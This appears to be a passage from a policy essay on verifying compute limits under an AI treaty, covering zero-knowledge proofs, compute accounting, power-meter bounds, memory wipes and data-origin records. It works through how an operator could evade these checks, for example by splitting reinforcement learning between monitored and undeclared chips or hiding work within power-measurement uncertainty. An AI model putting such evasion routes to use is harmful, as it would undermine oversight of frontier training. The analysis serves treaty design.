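The trainer could also comply by using an even smaller adapter. Between steps it has to keep about 12 bytes per weight, for a 32-bit copy and the two running averages that Adam uses. An adapter of 80,000 weights would need about 1 MB for this, which leaves room for half a million tokens of rollouts in the same input. Training on them takes at most 1.1 × 10¹⁷ operations, about 50% more than serving the million-token request. So by this definition, reinforcement learning with a very small adapter looks almost the same as inference.

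The value of compartmentalization against reinforcement learning depends on how much a large model can learn through 80,000 weights, which is an empirical question. This doesn't contradict Reuter and colleagues, who argue only that a data center could not pass their checks while carrying out a frontier training run, even with training algorithms designed for evasion. The margins in the table support their claim for pretraining and for reinforcement learning that changes all the weights.

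The operator also can't be allowed to replace the frozen files often. If it could commit to a new set every ten minutes, each weight update would become a new starting point. The hash hides the weights, so the verifier couldn't tell a retrained model from a different product. Model changes would have to be rare or limited to registered weights, and proving that a hidden file is on the register without revealing it is a further problem. Regularly wiping the racks' memory might make up for a weak check on these changes.

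Synthetic data generation passes both this test and ordinary replay because each document comes from a small prompt and a frozen model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the prover show that a statement is true without revealing why. Here, the prover would show that a registered model produced a given output from a given input, while keeping the model's weights secret. The verifier could check the proof mathematically instead of rerunning the model, so no foreign machine would handle the prover's data.

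The drawback is that making the proof takes a lot of computation. Cankaya's draft cites zkLLM, a proving system that took 803 seconds on one A100 accelerator to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. The pass itself takes well under a second, so proving it took a few thousand times as much work. Proving only a random sample of requests makes this practical. Cankaya calculates that 100 accelerators in a fleet of 200,000 could make about 11,000 proofs a day. A day without a failed proof would show, with 95% confidence, that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules.

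The overhead was much worse in an informal measurement on very small models, where proving that one token came from a committed model took over a million times as long as the original computation. Even so, a site that spent 0.1% of its compute on proofs could prove one token in every billion. The verifier would challenge about 2,000 of the example run's tokens, and the run would almost certainly fail the check.

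That estimate was too optimistic, because the proof may have to cover every token in the context as well as the new one. With contexts of 10,000 tokens, the overhead would be another 10,000 times higher. The site could then prove only one token in 10 trillion, and the chance of catching the example run would drop to about 18%. The prover may be able to avoid this extra overhead by publishing hashes of the intermediate results it stores for earlier tokens, since it could then prove a single step starting from those results. Specialists also expect better methods soon.

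The estimate of how much data an operator could smuggle out also rose. At one proof per billion tokens, an operator could expect roughly a billion false steps to go undetected. If each carried one token's worth of hidden data, the total would be a few gigabytes. But a step also produces intermediate results, around 30 KB per token in a large model. If those can carry hidden data too, the total is tens of terabytes, which is more than enough for the weights of the example model.

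*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a kind of proof that takes less computation. The prover commits to its weights and to a record of the computation, then opens only the entries that the check requires. The verifier sees those entries, so the prover gives up some secrecy.

Proofs have an exactness problem too, because most proving systems use whole-number arithmetic and so prove a close approximation of what the accelerator computed. Cankaya regards emulating the chip's rounding inside a proof as an open problem. Programmers have also repeatedly left a necessary condition out of a proof's design, which lets a prover "prove" something false without anyone noticing.

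Proofs might also allow some training, which a rule of registered weights otherwise excludes. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a scheme in which the prover commits to the starting weights, the training data and a policy, then proves each training step. Software combines the step proofs into one proof that ends with a hash of the new weights. A verifier could add that hash to the register, knowing that only the declared training had turned the old model into the new one.

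In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose a scheme for pretraining that would prove the floating-point arithmetic the accelerators performed, rather than an approximation of it. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months to build and add less than 10% to the cost of training, and they list 13 open problems. Both schemes have the prover commit to a training plan before training starts. In reinforcement learning, most of the training data doesn't exist yet at that stage, so the prover would have to commit to each batch of rollouts as it appeared and prove that the current version of the model had generated it.

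## Accounting for computation that the taps do not cover

Taps and replay can show only what the tapped racks did. This is a particular weakness with reinforcement learning, because an operator can split a run, doing the generation at a monitored site and the smaller amount of gradient work elsewhere. Finding no training at the monitored site therefore does not rule out that the operator is training a model.

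Baker and colleagues split the task in two. A verifier has to account for the computing done in known data centers, and also has to establish that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. If a run might be divided, the verifier needs upper limits on four quantities:

- undeclared compute, meaning accelerators the verifier doesn't know about
- unexplained compute, meaning capacity at a known site that the declared work doesn't use up
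- incoming weights, including adapters and partial updates
- outgoing data on which someone could train a model

A loose limit on one of these matters less if another is tight. For example, undeclared accelerators are less useful for reinforcement learning if few rollouts can reach them.

### How much compute might go undeclared

The AI Futures Project estimates that, by the start of the deal, China could divert chips amounting to between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China begins a year before the deal starts and carries out the diversion competently, and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies just as competently.

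Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains why the project expects to track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most chips are in data centers that use as much electricity as entire power plants produce, and customer records from companies such as NVIDIA and the chip manufacturer TSMC should lead to most of the rest.

Customer records are less reliable when buyers conceal where the chips are going. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million NVIDIA H100s into China, in violation of US export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total compute. The top of the range is more than five times the bottom, which suggests that inspectors would start with a poor inventory under a treaty. Not all of these chips would be undeclared, however, since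 many are presumably in ordinary data centers that inspectors could find.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has around 200 million, a share of 0.25%. The AI Futures Project expects such an effort to progress slowly because compute is a key driver of progress. This argument is reasonable when applied to pretraining, where all the work is part of computing gradients and the covert project would have to do all of it on its own chips.

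In reinforcement learning, the undeclared chips might have to do only the gradient work:

largest possible run = undeclared compute ÷ share of the run that is gradient work

A covert project could use the permitted compute at monitored sites for generation and its undeclared chips only for gradient work. Gradient work is 23% of the operations in the example run, so the same undeclared chips could support a run 4.3 times as large as they could in pretraining. If generation made up as large a share of the operations as it did for AlphaGo Zero, the factor would be about 500.

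A small share is also a lot of computing in absolute terms. By MIRI's figures, 500,000 H100s at full speed would take 34 minutes to reach 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's limit for a training run. If a state had that much undeclared compute, even perfect monitoring of its declared sites would not enforce the limit.

The search for hidden sites relies largely on people, and satellite images supplement it. Baker and colleagues write that whistleblower programs could start with little preparation, but their effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. Dividing a run could reduce the number of accomplices. Baker and colleagues designed their system to oversee thousands of chips used for several months, whereas the gradient work in the example run would occupy one rack for one to three weeks.

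### Matching declared work against capacity

At a known site, the verifier can use compute accounting, which compares the work the operator declares with the work the hardware could have done. Any difference is either idle time or unexplained compute.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* outlines how this accounting might work. Replay reveals the batch sizes, the software routines and how the operator divided the model among accelerators. The verifier uses these to simulate how much memory, memory speed and arithmetic the declared work needed, then compares the result with the number of tokens the site produced. The draft has no measured results yet because the research it refers to is unpublished.

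Counting arithmetic alone would leave most of the accelerators' capacity unexplained. Each token at the example site takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ operations, so an accelerator generating 1,000 tokens a second performs 7.4 × 10¹³ operations a second. That is about 7% of what an H100 can do, and a smaller share of what the example site's faster accelerators can do. To explain the rest, the simulation has to show that memory speed was the bottleneck, which requires an accurate model of the hardware. Baker and colleagues list this kind of modeling as an open problem.

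Genuine idle time is another source of error. One trainer rack is 1% of the example site, and GPU utilization on the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied varied by far more than that between day and night. A trainer rack could therefore easily go unnoticed in a site-wide total, so the verifier would have to account for computation rack by rack.

### What a power meter can rule out

A power meter outside the chips could provide an independent check, because every operation uses energy. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work such a meter could miss, using measurements they made on NVIDIA A100 accelerators.

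The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. It depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where in memory they are stored, and the chip's voltage. A little expensive work can use exactly as much energy as a lot of cheap work. Two things limit the hidden work: the energy that the verifier can't attribute with certainty, and the time that the declared work leaves free. The upper bound is the smaller of the two:

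β = min(s × h + b, (1 − h) × γ)

Here *β* is the hidden work as a fraction of what the machine could do in the declared number format, and *h* is the fraction of the machine's capacity that the declared work occupies. Uncertainty about how much energy the declared work uses determines *s*, and uncertainty about idle power determines *b*. Both *s* and *b* are larger if hidden operations use little energy. The factor *γ* is how many times faster the hidden work could run in another format.

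For declared work in a 16-bit format, the measured cost ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. The cheapest hidden operation, in an 8-bit format, cost 0.51. This gives *s* = (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.14. The idle-power range of 41 watts gives *b* ≈ 0.26, and 8-bit operations run twice as fast, so *γ* = 2. The worst case occurs when declared work occupies 42% of the machine:

energy limit: 2.14 × 0.42 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

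time limit: (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

The meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. This bound is cautious because it combines several extremes that a real program may not be able to reach together. But Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of workloads that used the same total energy, and in one pair the second workload did extra work equal to 41% of capacity. The true limit for this accelerator is therefore between 41% and 116%. Gradient work would probably need a 16-bit format, which would lower the upper bound to 66%.

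The bound for 8-bit work falls if the verifier knows more. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| Condition | Upper bound on hidden work |
|---|---|
| The declared work used its declared number format | 1.16 |
| The verifier reruns the declared work to measure its energy cost, and knows the chip's operating conditions | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as two language-model computations that Kimpson and colleagues measured | 0.071 |
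| The chip was never in its cold idle state | 0.059 |

The second condition is the most important and the hardest to meet. Without knowing the clock speed, which is linked to voltage, the verifier gains almost nothing from rerunning the work, and the bound stays near 1. Kimpson and colleagues know of no ready-to-deploy method for checking the clock, though an antenna beside the rack might detect it. The third condition is an assumption about what a cheating operator would want to compute. It is plausible for training, but the two computations came from a single 6.9-billion-parameter model.

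If these fractions applied to the whole example site, the lowest would correspond to about six racks of hidden work, six times what the trainer in the example run needs. That comparison is only illustrative, because Kimpson and colleagues measured one model of accelerator, used its internal energy counter instead of an external meter, and derived no bound for a facility. Their method also works only if the declared work really took place, so it must be combined with replay or something similar. Metering each rack would still be worthwhile, because hidden training spread thinly over many racks would have to exchange data across the tapped links, where a bandwidth limit could restrict it.

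### Wiping memory

To control which weights enter a rack, the verifier has the operator wipe everything in its memory and reload only registered weights. In principle, what the rack holds should not matter, because replay already checks whatever leaves it. Wiping limits how much unapproved material a rack can accumulate, as a backup in case replay misses something.

The operator has to prove the erasure on hardware that the verifier doesn't trust. The engineering firm Amodo Design has tested a method for this, which samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes. It works in three steps:

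1. The verifier sends a random starting number.
2. The machine uses it to calculate values that fill all its memory. Each value depends on earlier ones, so there is no quick way to work out a single value later.
3. The verifier asks for the values at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer. A machine that had kept other data there would not have time to recalculate the missing values.

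The machine has to fill everything at once, or it could move data from one part of memory to another during the wipe.

Disks are the main obstacle to wiping. Amodo's test drive had an advertised speed of 4,000 MB a second but averaged about 160 while filling one terabyte. At that speed, wiping a GB200 system with 15 TB of storage would take around 24 hours. Without the disks, the estimate for one rack tray is 43 minutes. Both figures extrapolate from smaller tests. samdorey now expects less than one gigabyte or so to remain unwiped if the operating system is small enough, whereas an early reading of the results put the amount at more than 100 TB per rack. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

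To make wipes faster, Amodo plans to try filling the disks in parallel. Another proposal is to keep the disks outside the racks, which would leave only the 43-minute part. A third is to send random data from servers that the verifier controls. Amodo calculates that filling a rack's 500 TB over one ordinary 400-gigabit link would take two to three hours. It would take about two minutes at 4 TB a second, a rough estimate of the combined speed of all the rack's back-end links.

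Wipes need to be fast because they must be frequent to be useful against weight updates. With a limit of 10 MB a second, a rack can take in 864 GB in a day, more than the 107 to 644 GB of changed weights expected late in a long run. To keep it from accumulating even 107 GB, the verifier would have to wipe it about every three hours. At 43 minutes per wipe, that would take up roughly a quarter of the rack's working time, while a daily wipe would take up only 3%. Neither schedule would do much about a small adapter, which could be sent to the rack again within a couple of minutes.

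A related test could check a rack's contents without erasing them. The verifier would ask for random pieces of the registered weights and time the answers. Local memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one to two microseconds. According to Cankaya's working draft, nobody appears to have shown that the two can be told apart over a data center network.

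### Where data goes and where it came from

None of these checks would detect synthetic data generation any better than replay does, because the operator can declare the work truthfully. A treaty could instead restrict where the output goes, or require anyone who trains a model to show where the data came from.

Cankaya's draft would require nearly all traffic leaving the generating site to be reproducible from incoming traffic. Guards or cameras would also monitor who enters and leaves, and which devices they handle. Hidden channels limited to about a kilobit a second would be far too slow to carry data of this size.

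The ordinary route is harder to control, because customers are entitled to the output they request. A rule requiring the operator to identify any customer or storage system that receives more than a set amount would be weak, because output can be split among many accounts, as in the distillation that Anthropic described. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, the traffic that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba averaged about 3 billion tokens a day. Divided among the 3,500 accounts active at its peak, that is less than a million tokens a day each, about as much as 40 average users of the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied. A limit low enough to catch those accounts would also cover many small businesses.

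Records at the receiving site look more promising. A treaty could extend Cankaya's proposed rule on fingerprinting training data into a record of origin:

1. Before training, the developer gives the verifier hashes of all the data, with a stated source for each item.
2. If the source is a model, the record refers to the matching hash from a tap at the site that generated the text.
3. The verifier picks items at random, and the developer shows in a secured room that they match their stated sources.

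The hashes need little storage. A trillion tokens divided into documents of 700 tokens would require about 46 GB of 32-byte hashes. Sampling works as it does for replay, so a few thousand checks would probably expose even a small share of false records. The verifier would no longer have to guess a text's purpose at the time a model generates it. If a declared run later used the text, the operations that generated it could count toward the run's total under the treaty.

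Origin records would be weakest for text that developers collect from the internet, much of which has no reliable history. They would also have to include every step of cleaning and editing, because hashes match only exact copies. Most importantly, the rule applies only to declared training. Someone training on undeclared accelerators would keep no records for the verifier, so the verifier would still need to search for hidden chips.

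### The cost in secrecy

Each of these checks gives the verifier information that the prover may have good reason to protect. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that this could make an agreement harder to reach even as monitoring improves. States that fear espionage restrict access, which leaves uncertainty about compliance. Domestic opponents use that uncertainty to demand stricter verification, which increases the fear of espionage.

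Daley's historical example is the 1963 negotiation over a nuclear test ban. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, partly because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, rather than findings from seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

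The power measurements illustrate this conflict. A meter that reports only energy reveals little about a model but leaves a bound of 1.16, even if the verifier can confirm the number format. To reduce the bound to 0.34, the verifier has to rerun the declared work, which means processing the prover's code and data. Even the energy readings may reveal more than intended. Daley warns that a series of seemingly harmless reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a state can mobilize its chips, especially if an adversary combined them with satellite images and hiring records. The adversary could also keep the reports and analyze them later with better AI.

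Other checks expose different sensitive information. A full chip inventory would show a rival the size of a country's computing base. Destination rules reveal who the customers are, and origin records reveal how a developer assembles its training data, a method that may be among its most valuable secrets. Hashes hide the contents of items the verifier doesn't sample, but not the number of items or the types of sources.

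Memory wiping is a partial exception to Daley's argument. The verifier sees only random values it could have calculated itself, the amount of memory, and the time the machine takes to fill it. The main drawback is lost working time, so faster wipes would increase assurance with almost no extra exposure. Bandwidth limits have the same advantage. This is a reason to develop both further before relying on checks that read prompts or training data.

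For the checks that do handle secrets, Daley proposes a requirement called filterability. The inspected party should be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed, so it doesn't have to trust the inspectors to ignore everything else. Cankaya's secured room is an attempt at this, since the prover sees every bit that leaves the room. Daley considers it unproven that any such system would work against a state, and points out that it could not control what intelligence agencies learned elsewhere.

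Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could centralize information and power domestically, and that a government could abuse tools intended for treaty compliance. They suggest limiting the system to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The first safeguard conflicts with the need to detect divided runs, because finding a single trainer rack would require monitoring much smaller clusters, including many that belong to universities and ordinary companies.

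Delay can also protect secrets, since operators reveal less by answering questions about old records than by allowing live access. But Daley argues that discovering a prohibited run after someone has trained and copied the model provides information too late to serve as a warning. Cankaya's draft allows challenges months after the event, by which time the six-rack version of the example run could already have produced its model.
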